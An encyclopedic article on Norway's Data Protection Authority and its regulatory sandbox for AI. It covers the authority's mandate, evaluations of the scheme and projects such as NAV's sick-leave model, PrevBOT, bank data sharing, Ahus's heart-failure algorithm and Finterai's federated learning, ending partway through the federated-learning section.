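# Norway's Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) and its regulatory sandbox for artificial intelligence

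## The authority and how its sandbox works

Datatilsynet, Norway's Data Protection Authority, is the public body in Oslo that supervises compliance with the country's data protection law. Since 2020 it has also run a regulatory sandbox, in which it gives selected projects close guidance for a limited time. A company, hospital or public agency that wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) or other new technology on personal data can apply to work through the legal questions with the authority's staff, free of charge. At the end of each project, Datatilsynet publishes an exit report with the conclusions. The report is guidance for anyone with a similar problem and is not binding on the authority or the participant.

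### Mandate, powers and caseload

Most of the law that Datatilsynet enforces comes from the EU. Norway is not a member, but it adopts much EU law through the European Economic Area (EEA), and in 2018 it made the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) part of its Personal Data Act. The GDPR takes precedence where it conflicts with other Norwegian law. Datatilsynet also supervises the use of personal data under separate acts on police registers, health registers, patient records and credit information.

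The GDPR requires the authority to be independent. According to DFØ's *Både vaktbikkje og førerhund* (2024), an evaluation by the state's agency for public and financial management, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance handles the authority's budget and administration, while the Ministry of Justice is responsible for the Personal Data Act. The government cannot instruct Datatilsynet in a case or reverse its decisions. Appeals go to Personvernnemnda, an independent board of seven members that can review all aspects of a case, including the authority's use of discretion.

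Datatilsynet can forbid an organisation to process personal data, order it to correct or delete the data, and impose fines. It uses these powers fairly rarely. According to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*, it made 667 formal decisions that year, 36 of which contained sanctions or other corrective measures. Two were fines, and the larger, NOK 4 million against the telecoms company Telenor, is under appeal. The authority admits that it avoided corrective measures where it could, because they take longer and it had too few staff.

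Datatilsynet had 65 employees at the end of 2025, including twelve students working quarter-time. That was three fewer than in 2022, while new cases rose from 3,519 to 5,532 over the same period. Complaints from private individuals more than doubled in 2025, from 902 to 1,848. A new online form probably explains some of this increase, but Datatilsynet also points to complaints written with AI tools, of which it received four in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. These tend to cite many legal provisions without making clear what happened. The sandbox draws on the same lawyers and technologists who handle these cases and complaints.

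### The GDPR ideas behind the projects

*Personal data* means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or by combining sources. Examples include names, bank transactions, pupils' activity logs and faces on surveillance video. *Processing* covers nearly everything that can be done with such data, including training a model on them. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, which is why anonymisation comes up so often in AI projects.

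The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It has the main responsibility for following the rules and must be able to show that it does. A supplier that handles data only on the controller's instructions is a *processor* and has fewer duties. The distinction can matter a lot to a small software company.

Processing personal data is lawful only if the controller has a *legal basis*, which is one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest or under official authority, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

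Public bodies usually rely on a legal obligation or a public task, and then Article 6 is not enough by itself. They also need a *supplementary legal basis*, a provision in national law that gives them the obligation or task. For example, a statute that requires a welfare agency to follow up with people on sick leave clearly allows a caseworker to read the file of the person she is helping. It is much less clear whether the statute also allows the agency to train a model on thousands of old files. More intrusive processing requires a clearer provision.

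Article 9 forbids processing *special categories* of personal data unless one of its exceptions applies, and the controller needs that exception in addition to a legal basis under Article 6. These categories include information on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

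A controller that plans high-risk processing must first write a *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA). In it, the controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and the measures to reduce those risks. If a high risk remains after those measures, the controller must consult the authority before starting the processing.

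### Where the sandbox came from

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, where supervisors in several countries let firms try new products on a limited number of customers, for a limited time and under close monitoring. The British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), runs a sandbox for products and services that use personal data, and Datatilsynet based much of its working method on it. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from the Norwegian consultancy Agenda Kaupang, describes this history.

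Erna Solberg's government announced the sandbox in its national AI strategy of January 2020. It hoped the sandbox would help companies understand the rules better and move from testing to launch sooner, and let the authorities see new technology early enough to spot the risks. Datatilsynet opened the scheme in the autumn of 2020, initially for two years, and the first projects started in March 2021.

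The ministries that funded the sandbox gave few instructions because they knew little about sandboxes and did not want to steer an independent authority. So Datatilsynet worked out the method as it went along, together with its first four participants, some of whom had expected something more finished. The workshops shaped the result in some of those early projects, while in others the parties mostly exchanged drafts and used the workshops to present them. Agenda Kaupang thought the authority could have been franker about how experimental the first round was.

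### One project from application to exit report

Akershus University Hospital (Ahus), near Oslo, was developing an algorithm called EKG AI to predict patients' likelihood of heart failure. It wanted to know whether the algorithm might treat some groups unfairly, and what it could do about that. It applied to the sandbox in the third round, which closed on 25 March 2022 with eleven applicants.

Applicants at that time had to meet four requirements. The project had to use AI or otherwise concern it, the project had to benefit individuals or society, the applicant had to stand to gain from taking part, and Datatilsynet had to be the competent supervisory authority. Datatilsynet then looked for qualifying projects that raised questions many others shared and on which the law was uncertain. It also wanted a mix of public and private bodies, large and small.

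Applicants first completed a light application to find out whether their project suited the sandbox, then a more thorough one after a conversation with the authority. An internal committee from several disciplines interviewed every applicant. An outside reference group then helped judge the benefit to society. Its members came from Innovation Norway, the Norwegian Computing Center, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and the professional association Tekna. Datatilsynet's management made the final choice. On 18 May 2022, the authority announced three new projects, from Ahus, the Oslo public transport company Ruter and the video surveillance company Doorkeeper.

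Datatilsynet and the participant then scope the project by agreeing on the topics and writing a plan for what guidance the participant needs and how the authority will give it. According to the sandbox's framework document, a project is expected to include three to five workshops over three to six months. Datatilsynet assembles a team of lawyers, technologists, social scientists and communications staff to suit the project's needs, and it can bring in other authorities when a question falls within their area of law. In the Ahus project, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud took part in the work on bias.

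Work on the exit report starts during the workshops, and Datatilsynet has the main responsibility for writing it. The reference group sees the draft before the authority approves it. Datatilsynet's English index, *Reports from the sandbox projects*, dates the Ahus report 7 February 2023, nearly nine months after the hospital was admitted to the sandbox. Participants complained to Agenda Kaupang about how long approval took, and the authority's staff agreed.

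Datatilsynet cannot exempt participants from the law, in the sandbox or anywhere else. It also does not approve their products or provide a test platform or technical infrastructure. The authority says it does not intend to take corrective measures against a participant during the project, which lasts a few months, but this gives no immunity afterwards. Participants remain responsible for following the law, and a later inspection can reach a less favourable conclusion than the exit report. Datatilsynet publishes the results in full, partly so that participants do not gain a private advantage over competitors.

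### Applications, money and a wider remit

The first round drew 25 applications and the second 21, with four places in each. Interest then fell, with eleven organisations applying for three places in 2022 and six for two places in early 2023. Datatilsynet attributed the decline to less marketing and a narrower description of the projects it wanted. Many of the early applicants had mainly asked about their legal basis, which was not what the authority most wanted to explore, and Agenda Kaupang suspected that some of them had misunderstood what a regulatory sandbox is. Private applicants outnumbered public ones in every round, by 41 to 22 in all, and health was the largest field, with 19 applications. The researchers Paul and Åm counted 16 projects that the sandbox had taken on by the end of 2024.

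The sandbox's budget was NOK 3 million in 2020, NOK 9 million in 2021 and NOK 9.2 million in 2022, with up to six ministries contributing. *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), the annual letter of allocation from Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, sets aside NOK 6 million of the authority's NOK 91.6 million for the sandbox. A further NOK 3.9 million goes to the separate sandbox that the EU's AI Act requires. The original sandbox therefore has about a third less money than in 2022, before adjusting for inflation, and a broader job.

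In 2023, the government made the sandbox permanent and extended it from AI to "privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation" in general. The ministry reasoned that many organisations hold back from things the law allows because the rules are complicated and the penalties severe. This problem also arises without AI, such as when a bank wants to warn another bank about a fraudster, and several of the latest projects are of this kind.

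The table lists the projects in rough order of admission. Some dates in the English index are those of later updates. Finterai's project, for example, began in 2021 but is listed there under November 2025. The table therefore gives the year of admission for the first twelve projects and the year of the exit report for the rest. The index also omits two projects, Age Labs from the first round and LawAi, which was admitted after the first four rounds and is not in the table.

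| Participant | Year | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Age Labs | 2021 | Can anonymisation open up biobank data for the early detection of age-related disease? |
| Secure Practice | 2021 | How can a service profile employees' cyber risk in order to adapt their security training? |
| NAV (labour and welfare administration) | 2021 | May it predict which people on sick leave will need follow-up? |
| AVT (municipal association KS, University of Bergen, Oslo's education agency) | 2021 | How can schools analyse pupils' activity data and still protect their privacy? |
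| Finterai | 2021 | Can banks train a shared money-laundering model without sharing data? |
| Simplifai and NVE (energy regulator) | 2021 | May public bodies let machine learning record and archive e-mail? |
| Helse Bergen (hospital trust) | 2021 | May a hospital predict which patients will soon be readmitted? |
| Ahus, EKG AI | 2022 | Can a heart-failure algorithm discriminate? |
| Ruter | 2022 | How should a transport app explain its use of AI? |
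| Doorkeeper | 2022 | Can video analysis that masks faces and bodies make surveillance less intrusive? |
| Police University College, PrevBOT | 2023 | Could a tool patrol the open internet to detect the grooming of children? |
| Mobai and partners, SALT | 2023 | How can face recognition verify identity with less risk to biometric data? |
| NTNU (university) | 2024 | What happens to personal data when an organisation turns on Microsoft 365 Copilot? |
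| Ahus, power of attorney | 2025 | How can patients without digital skills use home monitoring through someone else? |
| Several payment-sector actors | 2026 | What may payment providers share to stop fraud? |
| Stø (BankID) | 2026 | Can providers of digital services share more data from BankID? |
| Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift | 2026 | Can the public report suspected insurance fraud through a common channel? |
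| Eika Gruppen and KPMG | 2026 | How far may banks share data against money laundering? |

Totals vary slightly depending on whether one counts places or projects. Simplifai and NVE, for example, took two of the four places in the second round but shared one project.

### Two evaluations

Agenda Kaupang based its 2023 evaluation of the sandbox on documents and 25 interviews or conversations: 13 with outside experts and representatives of other organisations, six with project participants, four with the funding ministries and two with Datatilsynet's staff and managers. A technologist from the University of Agder and a lawyer from Deloitte gave expert help.

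The participants were very satisfied. They valued having a critical partner who asked why they did things a certain way, and several singled out the help with their DPIAs. One company said it had learned which system architecture would keep it from taking on too large a role under the GDPR. Some thought a law firm could have made some of the same assessments, but that Datatilsynet's view carried more weight, especially where there was no case law. The consultants concluded that participants would probably not have got the same benefits elsewhere.

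That conclusion deserves some caution because it rests largely on the accounts of participants, who had won scarce places and received free advice. The evaluators' only comparison was one informant from an organisation that could have taken part but did not. They also did not assess cost-effectiveness. It is therefore unclear whether spending the NOK 9 million a year on ordinary guidance would have done more good.

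The criticism is more informative, since the interviewees had less reason to offer it. Datatilsynet had strong legal expertise but limited technical expertise, and when a project had plenty of technical knowledge, it usually came from the participant. This matters because a technical design can sometimes solve a problem that legal analysis cannot. Some exit reports were superficial, and the reports seldom referred to existing practice or to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body in which Europe's data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR. Developers with similar problems could not always use the reports.

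The sandbox's lessons also did not spread widely. Its newsletter grew from 115 recipients in August 2021 to 591 in March 2023, but several experts thought it mostly reached people who already followed Datatilsynet, whom they called "the congregation". Universities and large technology companies hardly noticed. This is a serious weakness for a scheme that takes a handful of projects a year. The staff recognised this, and said that without wide publication they would in practice be offering free consultancy to a few.

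The consultants also noted that caseworkers who normally carry out inspections found it hard to switch to open-ended advice, and that some lawyers disliked giving advice they were not completely sure of. The following year, DFØ examined this tension between inspecting and advising across the whole authority. The title of its report asks whether Datatilsynet should be both a watchdog and a guide dog. After 23 interviews inside the authority, talks with 15 outside informants and visits to the Danish and Swedish authorities, DFØ concluded that it should.

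Most of the people DFØ spoke to saw no conflict between guidance and enforcement. Inspections show where organisations need help, and organisations learn more from an inspection that comes with advice. But DFØ also heard that some private companies hesitate to contact Datatilsynet because they fear that what they say will lead to an inspection. An authority is also careful about what it recommends when it may later have to judge a case. DFØ advised against strictly separating the two roles within the organisation, because that would waste scarce expertise. It wanted staff to be clear about which role they are in, and to give concrete advice without binding themselves at a later inspection. This is difficult because the more concrete the advice is, the harder it is to depart from later.

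DFØ's informants were mostly positive about the sandbox, and many wanted more guidance of that kind. Critics outside the authority wanted it to go further and test the limits of the rules. One said "There is limited play in the sandbox" and suggested special legislation for trials. Some inside the authority objected that the sandbox took lawyers away from handling complaints, which took about a year to settle in 2023, compared with 101 days in Sweden and 85 in Denmark. DFØ proposed using a simpler form of the sandbox's working method elsewhere, so that more than a few organisations would benefit.

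### The changes of 2025

Datatilsynet has since reorganised the sandbox, which it presents as a response to Agenda Kaupang's evaluation. In 2025 it began admitting projects continuously instead of in rounds with fixed deadlines, and it changed how extensive its reports are so that it could share findings faster and more simply. It also now uses examples from the sandbox in the general guidance on its website. One full-time coordinator runs the scheme with staff borrowed from the rest of the organisation.

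It finished two projects that year and had eight under way at year-end. Most of those belonged to a joint sandbox with Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisory authority, on sharing data to fight economic crime. The annual report puts the number of joint projects at four in some places and five in others. Four exit reports appeared in February 2026. The joint sandbox responds to a complaint DFØ had heard from the finance sector, that banks could not get further with sharing data to fight fraud unless Datatilsynet worked with them. It also addresses a limit of the old scheme, under which a project could stall on rules that another authority managed and Datatilsynet had no say over.

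## Projects that ran into the limits of the law

The main question in several sandbox projects was whether the participant could lawfully use the data at all, which better technical design could not settle. NAV, the AVT schools project and the Police University College worked in the public sector, so they needed a supplementary legal basis in Norwegian law as well as a ground in the GDPR. The banks in the joint sandbox with Finanstilsynet were limited by their duty of confidentiality before they got to the GDPR.

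### NAV and the length of sick leave

NAV, the labour and welfare administration, must meet with a person on sick leave, their employer and their doctor before the absence passes 26 weeks, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. Its advisers must decide by week 17 whether to call the meeting, so they need to judge whether the person will be well about two months later. NAV suspected it held too many of these meetings and built a machine-learning model to predict the length of the absence. Advisers would still make the decision, but NAV planned to show them the prediction, along with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one.

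The tool was almost ready when NAV entered the sandbox, and NAV had already done thorough legal assessments. The exit report, NAV (2022), treats developing the model and using it as separate legal questions because they involve different people's data. NAV needed the records of many people who had previously been on sick leave to train the model, including their diagnoses, absence histories and free text from sick notes, whereas an adviser using it needs data about the person whose case they are handling.

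NAV relied on the exercise of official authority as its legal basis under Article 6, and on the Article 9 exception for social security to process health data. For its supplementary legal basis, it pointed mainly to the National Insurance Act, which contains the rule on the meeting and a general power to collect information, and to the duty in the Public Administration Act to clarify a case before deciding it.

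Datatilsynet doubted that these provisions covered development. On a natural reading, they let NAV process data to decide whether a particular person needs a meeting, but do not indicate that it may use former clients' data to build a tool. Development would also involve far more data than the advisers' current assessments, much of it about health and all of it about people whose cases were over. Such intrusive processing needed a provision clear enough for people to foresee what the state would do with their data.

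NAV had a better case for using the model than for developing it. It argued that the law did not have to mention prediction models, as long as the method was necessary and proportionate for deciding about the meeting. Datatilsynet accepted that NAV could have a legal basis for this use, but only if it also had one for the development. That condition removes most of the value of the favourable answer. Datatilsynet's short English summary, *NAV*, lists the two conclusions without the condition, so a hurried reader could think that NAV was free to use the model it had already built.

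NAV also hoped to fully automate the decision eventually. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. People called to a meeting have to attend and can ultimately lose their sickness benefit if they don't, so Article 22 could prohibit an automated summons. An automated decision not to call a meeting might be permissible, since the person can still ask for one, although not everyone on sick leave has the energy to do so. Even if an adviser made the final decision, an adviser with a heavy caseload might simply accept every prediction.

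The law also limited the work on fairness. NAV wanted to compare the model's results across groups, for example by sex, age or diagnosis. It could do this fairly easily with information that the model already used. Adding other sensitive information just to look for discrimination would require a new legal assessment, even though the purpose was to protect the people concerned. The participants thought anonymised or synthetic data might help, but did not explore this in depth.

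Datatilsynet concluded that NAV would need a clear provision in law to develop the model further. It wanted a full legislative process, with public consultation, so that the use of AI in public administration would have democratic backing. Years later, *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025), a study of the sandbox, found no apparent follow-up. The officials interviewed for the study were surprised, given NAV's size and political influence.

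### AVT and pupils' activity data

The AVT (Activity Data for Assessment and Adaptation) project brought together the municipal association KS, Oslo's education agency and SLATE, a research centre for learning technology at the University of Bergen. They were developing a tool to track pupils' performance in digital learning apps and suggest exercises suited to each pupil. SLATE also brought in a legal scholar, Malgorzata Cyndecka (SLATE, 2021). The partners and Datatilsynet spent two workshops on the legal basis.

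Datatilsynet preferred "public interest" to "legal obligation" as the ground for the processing. Norwegian schools have a duty to give pupils a good education and help each of them progress, but the "legal obligation" ground covers only processing that is necessary to meet such a duty. According to Paul and Åm, Datatilsynet did not think it evident that schools needed a data-heavy AI system to do their job. A teacher can adapt lessons without one. Paul and Åm describe "public interest" as the stricter ground. Under the GDPR, people have a right to object to processing in the public interest, but not to processing that a legal obligation requires. This right matters in a school, where pupils and parents have little power over which tools the teachers use.

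Relying on public interest still required a supplementary legal basis, and Datatilsynet found the existing one insufficient. It had particular doubts about training a model on pupils' data. The reasoning resembles that in the NAV case. Pupils and parents cannot tell from a general duty to educate children that a school may log pupils' work in detail and use the logs to develop an algorithm.

Parliament was about to amend the Education Act, so Datatilsynet advised the partners to use the opportunity to get a sufficient legal basis. In *The Expert Group's recommendations and proposals* (2023), a government-appointed expert group on learning analytics later called for clear frameworks that would protect pupils' privacy and still leave schools room to use the technology. The group had found considerable demand in the education sector for guidance on data protection and AI.

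### PrevBOT and online grooming

The Norwegian Police University College wanted to find out whether it could build a tool, PrevBOT, to detect grooming on the open internet, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse the child. It planned to train the tool on chat logs from criminal cases in which the courts had found grooming. PrevBOT would identify for the police the online meeting places that needed watching and flag suspicious conversations as they happened, so that the police could step in before any abuse.

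The college wanted to use a Tsetlin machine, a fairly new machine-learning method that sorts material into categories and whose results are easier to explain than a neural network's. Researchers had shown that neural networks could provide each of the features the college wanted, but it was not yet known whether a Tsetlin machine could combine them. Datatilsynet assessed the method only in theory.

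Because PrevBOT was only a concept, the sandbox concentrated on the research. Datatilsynet's summary, *The Norwegian Police University College*, says that the project worked out how the college could lawfully carry out the research, and that starting with data from criminal cases was ethical. Paul and Åm describe a more negative assessment. They report that Datatilsynet found no sufficient legal basis in the Police Databases Act for using old case files in the risk-assessment algorithms, and that it also objected to collecting live chats to create "linguistic fingerprints" for training, since this had no legal basis either.

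These accounts are hard to fully reconcile, but they may concern different things. Even if the Police Databases Act does not authorise the processing, a college may still be able to do research under other rules and with suitable safeguards. At the launch of the exit report, officials said that the assessment of training on court cases ran to 10–12 pages and that its answer was closer to "do it this way" than to a plain yes or no.

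Datatilsynet pointed out that permission to do research would be worth little if the police could never use the result. A working PrevBOT would have to process conversations between people unconnected to any crime, as well as those of victims and offenders. One official told Paul and Åm that it could prevent crime and make society better, but also had "the potential of being a mass surveillance tool". Datatilsynet was also concerned that the tool's purpose could gradually change. The college wanted to stop grooming attempts, but others might later want to use the tool to gather evidence and pursue offenders. The authority advised the college to decide early which uses it considered unacceptable and design the tool to prevent them. It left open whether the police could lawfully use the tool and suggested a new sandbox project on that question.

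The government has since proposed clearer rules on how the police may develop technology. Its consultation paper on regjeringen.no would extend the Police Databases Act to the testing and development of information systems. The police could use personal data for this only if their purpose would be impossible or disproportionately difficult to achieve with anonymous or synthetic data. They would also have to discuss some projects with Datatilsynet in advance. The government followed up with a bill, also on regjeringen.no, in the 2025–2026 parliamentary session. Such rules could help with the problem of training data, but they would not determine whether the police may run a tool like PrevBOT on live conversations.

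### Sharing data against financial crime

In November 2024, Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet invited banks to propose projects on sharing data against economic crime. They accepted all five applications, as Finanstilsynet's *Fem prosjekter tas inn i den regulatoriske sandkassen for å utforske datadeling* (2025) announced on 17 February 2025. Four of the projects produced the exit reports of February 2026. The fifth was reduced to a single meeting with the authorities, which probably explains why the annual report refers to four joint projects in some places and five in others.

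Eika Gruppen, an alliance of nearly 50 local savings banks, worked with the consultancy KPMG on combating money laundering. Criminals often spread their transactions over several banks so that no single bank sees enough to become suspicious. Eika's banks cooperate closely but are separate companies, so the law treats information sharing between them like sharing between any other banks. Eika Gruppen and KPMG's *Sandkasserapport* (2026) describes the project's approach as deliberately "maximalist", chosen to find out where the legal limits were. The participants wrote the report and made the legal assessments themselves, with guidance from the two authorities.

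The order of the legal questions is important here. As Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts* explains, data protection law cannot permit sharing that a duty of confidentiality forbids. A bank must first find an exception to that duty, and only then ask whether the GDPR allows the sharing. There were three relevant exceptions:

- Section 16-2 of the Financial Institutions Act lets banks share information to detect or counter serious crime, but only in "special cases" and under a decision by the board.
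- Section 13-21 of the same act lets payment providers share payment information when this is necessary to combat payment fraud.
- Section 31 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act lets banks exchange necessary customer information when this is necessary for a closer investigation of a suspicious matter.

The participants tested these exceptions on three stages of a bank's work. The most ambitious idea was for banks to pool certain data at the detection stage, before any of them has a suspicion. They could then notice that the same person was trying to become a customer at many banks at once, or see a pattern in transactions that looked harmless separately. Current law does not allow this. The exception for money laundering requires grounds for an investigation, which the banks lack at this stage, and Finanstilsynet thought that using section 16-2 would stretch its intended purpose.

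Datatilsynet thought that sharing a few predefined pieces of basic customer information could be lawful under the GDPR if Parliament first changed the Financial Institutions Act. The banks would have to keep the data to an absolute minimum, limit access and storage time, and keep checking that the sharing was necessary. Sharing transactions would be much more intrusive, and the participants did not explore it further with the authority.

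The law left more room for sharing data once a bank had begun an investigation. Under the proposed system, an investigator first checks an alarm using only her own bank's data and dismisses it if it is clearly unfounded. If she escalates the case, she can see which other Eika banks hold data on the people involved and request particular categories from a standard list. The data arrive immediately because the banks have approved such requests in a general agreement. Eika and KPMG argued that the investigator's active choices to escalate and to request particular data satisfy the act's requirement that both the sharing and the information shared be necessary. Datatilsynet recommended requesting data step by step, and Finanstilsynet saw no obstacle to the general agreement.

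The last stage was assessing customers. Eika and KPMG proposed a central register where a bank could flag a customer it had good reason to suspect, so that the customer could not start afresh at another bank. Current law leaves little room for this. Banks generally may not reveal that they have reported someone for suspected money laundering, and an employee who does so through gross negligence can face a fine or, in special circumstances, up to a year in prison. Banks can therefore share suspicions of fraud more easily than suspicions of money laundering. The participants found this difference hard to justify.

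Finding a legal basis under the GDPR was less of a problem. The banks could not rely on a legal obligation, because the law permits them to share information but does not require it. Public interest and legitimate interest were both possible bases. The authorities also accepted that Article 22 would not be an obstacle if employees made the decisions about reporting or dropping customers.

The payment-fraud project had the most encouraging result. After six meetings with the authorities, DNB, Nordea, SpareBank 1, Eika Gruppen and Norsk Regnesentral concluded in *Datadeling for å bekjempe bedrageri* (2026) that section 13-21 already gives banks considerable freedom to share information. The section covers romance and investment scams in which victims make the payment themselves, and it probably covers information on the fraudsters' methods. It does not extend to telephone companies, although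 fraudsters often use calls and text messages. The group plans to share information manually at first and move to a central hub later, according to Hafsmoe and Bull-Berg's *Sandkassearbeidet med Finanstilsynet og Datatilsynet* (2026).

Stø, the company behind the electronic ID BankID, explored whether it could collect and share more data from the digital services where people use BankID. Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, an insurance industry body, proposed a channel for the public to report suspected insurance fraud.

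BN Bank and the tax research centre Skatteforsk had to scale back their project. They wanted to know whether banks could respond to small tax irregularities by advising the customer, and report the matter only if the behaviour continued. *Effektiv avdekking av skatterelatert økonomisk kriminalitet* (Reite, Alstadsæter and colleagues, 2026) describes how Økokrim, the national authority for economic crime, found no legal basis for this. The planned trials were dropped, which left little need for Datatilsynet and Finanstilsynet. The joint sandbox included both of those regulators, but the project also depended on Økokrim.

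The finance projects influenced legislation. Finanstilsynet used what it had learned from Eika and KPMG in its draft amendments to the Financial Institutions Act, and Datatilsynet used it in its response to the consultation. The draft removed the requirements of "special cases" and a board decision. The government presented its bill, Finansdepartementet's *Endringer i finansforetaksloven mv* (2026), on 20 March 2026. At first reading on 5 June, Parliament approved amendments that included the confidentiality rules, in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 69 (2025–2026)* (2026). The industry association Finans Norge (2026) partly credits the sandbox for the bill.

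### Adviser and enforcer

Paul and Åm, a political scientist and a sociologist, examined how this kind of work affects a regulator. They read the authority's annual reports, the 2023 evaluation, seminar transcripts, and every project plan and exit report up to 24 February 2025. They also interviewed three Datatilsynet officials between August and October 2024. Their study is therefore good evidence of how the authority sees its own role. It contains much less evidence of how participants see that role, and none from the people whose data the projects would use.

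They found that the officials saw themselves in three roles. As partners, the officials looked for solutions together with the participants, whereas they had previously kept their distance from anyone seeking guidance. Their second role was to make vague GDPR rules concrete, as when they explained the difference between a legal obligation and a public interest to the AVT partners. As learners, they picked up technical and sectoral knowledge from organisations such as NAV. This is quite a change for an authority known for strictness, which banned Norway's contact-tracing app in 2020.

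Paul and Åm worry most about the authority's role as a partner. An official who worked on the NAV case said that when the team met legal barriers to innovation, it would raise them, for example by pressing the ministry to change the law. The researchers see a conflict here, because the authority is supposed to enforce the rules that create those barriers. They also suspect that friendly, non-binding advice can hide a failure to decide, and that the authority may be tempted to tone down its concerns in public because it needs trust.

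The criticism is only partly convincing for NAV and AVT. Datatilsynet told both that their legal basis was doubtful or insufficient, and referred the matter to the legislature, where others could object. Quietly stretching the existing law would have been more worrying. The criticism fits the finance projects better, because the banks chose the problems, argued for wider sharing and wrote the reports, while their customers had no representative of their own in the meetings. Datatilsynet insisted on limits, but it was the only participant whose main job was to protect those customers' privacy.

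The officials answered that the sandbox is "not a compliance check", and that the authority can still take action against participants. They turn away clearly illegal projects, and said nothing "horrific" had come up so far, partly because most projects were at an early stage. They also expected the sandbox to make them better at enforcement, because they would know what to ask at inspections. This is plausible, but they gave no example of it happening.

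The officials largely agreed with their critics about follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one said. The difference between NAV and the banks suggests that what happens after a project depends heavily on who else is involved. Finanstilsynet was drafting amendments while it was advising the banks, whereas NAV's project ended with a general appeal to legislators. Datatilsynet has the power to inspect former participants, but one official thought it fairly unlikely that it would return to one with an enforcement action, given how few resources it has for inspections.

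## Projects about using AI safely in practice

The hospital Ahus, the start-up Finterai and the university NTNU mainly needed advice on safeguards. A hospital algorithm can miss illness more often in some groups of patients than in others. A model that several banks train together can reveal information about their customers even if the banks never exchange customer data. An office assistant can find documents that an employee should not have been able to open. Doubts about the legal basis came up in these projects too, but most of the advice was about how to build and use the systems.

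### Heart failure at Ahus

Ahus developed EKG AI in-house to help clinicians recognise heart failure from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Ranjbar, Skolt and colleagues from the hospital, Datatilsynet and the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud summarised the project in a two-page 2023 paper, *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*.

Good overall accuracy can hide very unequal error rates between groups. Suppose a hospital tests a tool for detecting heart failure on 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and a tenth of each group has the condition. The tool detects 81 of the 90 ill patients in the large group but only 5 of the 10 in the small one. It has found 86% of all cases but missed half of those in the small group.

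Ranjbar and colleagues list four sources of bias. One is the health service. If doctors have overlooked heart failure more often in some patients, some ill people will be recorded as healthy, and the algorithm will learn the mistake. Another is data collection, for instance when a group hardly appears in the training data. Developers can also introduce bias through design and deployment, such as by choosing an alarm threshold that suits only the majority. Finally, clinicians can misuse a sound tool or apply it to patients it was not made for.

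To test a tool for bias, a developer has to choose a numerical definition of fairness. Researchers often use *statistical parity*, under which the tool should flag the same share of each group, or *individual fairness*, under which similar people should get similar predictions. Neither is easy to apply to heart failure. The disease is much more common among the old than the young, so a tool that flagged equal shares of both would make many mistakes. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two patients are, so someone has to choose which differences count.

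The law does not settle the choice. The GDPR requires fairness without defining it, and Ranjbar and colleagues describe it as a principle that changes with society's views. They found the official guidance too general to express as a number. Anti-discrimination law, the Ombud's field, was more useful. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act prohibits discrimination on twelve grounds, including gender, ethnicity and age, so a developer at least knows which groups to compare.

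But hospitals often cannot make all of these comparisons, because they generally lack information on the protected grounds and collecting it could conflict with other rules. NAV had a similar problem when it wanted to check its sick-leave model.

The project judged the risk of bias in EKG AI to be low. The paper gives no error rates for different groups and does not say how large a difference would be acceptable, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. The paper also suggests that Ahus may still need to control the quality of its data, monitor the algorithm in use, retrain it when necessary and train the clinicians who rely on it.

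Ranjbar and colleagues also point out that a regulator may look at the whole course of treatment. It might then count a biased algorithm as fair if all patients get the same treatment in the end. This is reasonable if clinicians examine patients properly whatever the algorithm predicts. It is much less reassuring if clinicians come to trust low scores, because patients whose illness the algorithm misses would then get less follow-up.

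The Ombud turned its work on discrimination into more general advice in Aakenes Vik's guide *Innebygd diskrimineringsvern* (2023), which has questions for developers and users to ask in each of five phases of an AI project. Aakenes Vik also co-wrote the Ahus paper. The medical research has continued too. In *Associations between echocardiographic traits and AI-ECG predictions of heart failure*, Stenhede, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), including Ranjbar, studied how AI predictions of heart failure from ECGs relate to what doctors see on ultrasound.

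### Finterai and learning without pooled data

Banks have to look for money laundering, but each bank sees too few criminal transactions to learn reliably how they differ from ordinary ones. Their systems therefore flag far too many innocent transactions, which employees have to check by hand. More data would help, but the banks cannot simply share their customers' transactions.

Finterai wanted to solve this with *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. The company entered the sandbox in November 2021. Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator, joined the parts of the project that concerned financial law (Finanstilsynet, 2022). Three years later, the two authorities invited banks to their joint sandbox.

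The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, describes the general method as a cycle of local training and combination. For a group of banks, it could work like this:

1. Every bank receives a copy of the same model and trains it on its own transactions.
2. Each bank sends the changes in its model to a coordinator, while the transactions stay at the bank.
3. The coordinator combines the changes into a shared model.
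4. The banks receive the shared model and train it again on their own data, and the cycle repeats.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Three banks train a model in which a single number, or *weight*, determines how suspicious it is when a customer quickly sends money abroad. The weight starts at 0.20. Bank A trains on 60,000 transactions and ends up with 0.50, Bank B trains on 30,000 and gets 0.30, and Bank C trains on 10,000 and gets 0.10. The coordinator gives each bank influence in proportion to its data:

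0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.40

All three banks start the next round with a weight of 0.40. Bank C's model now reflects patterns that rarely appear in the bank's own data. Real models can have millions of weights, but the principle is the same.

The example also shows why keeping the data inside each bank does not guarantee secrecy. If Banks A and B compare their results, they can subtract their contributions from the shared weight and work out that Bank C's weight was 0.10. That reveals little about any one customer, but changes to many weights can reveal more when they are based on only a few customers.

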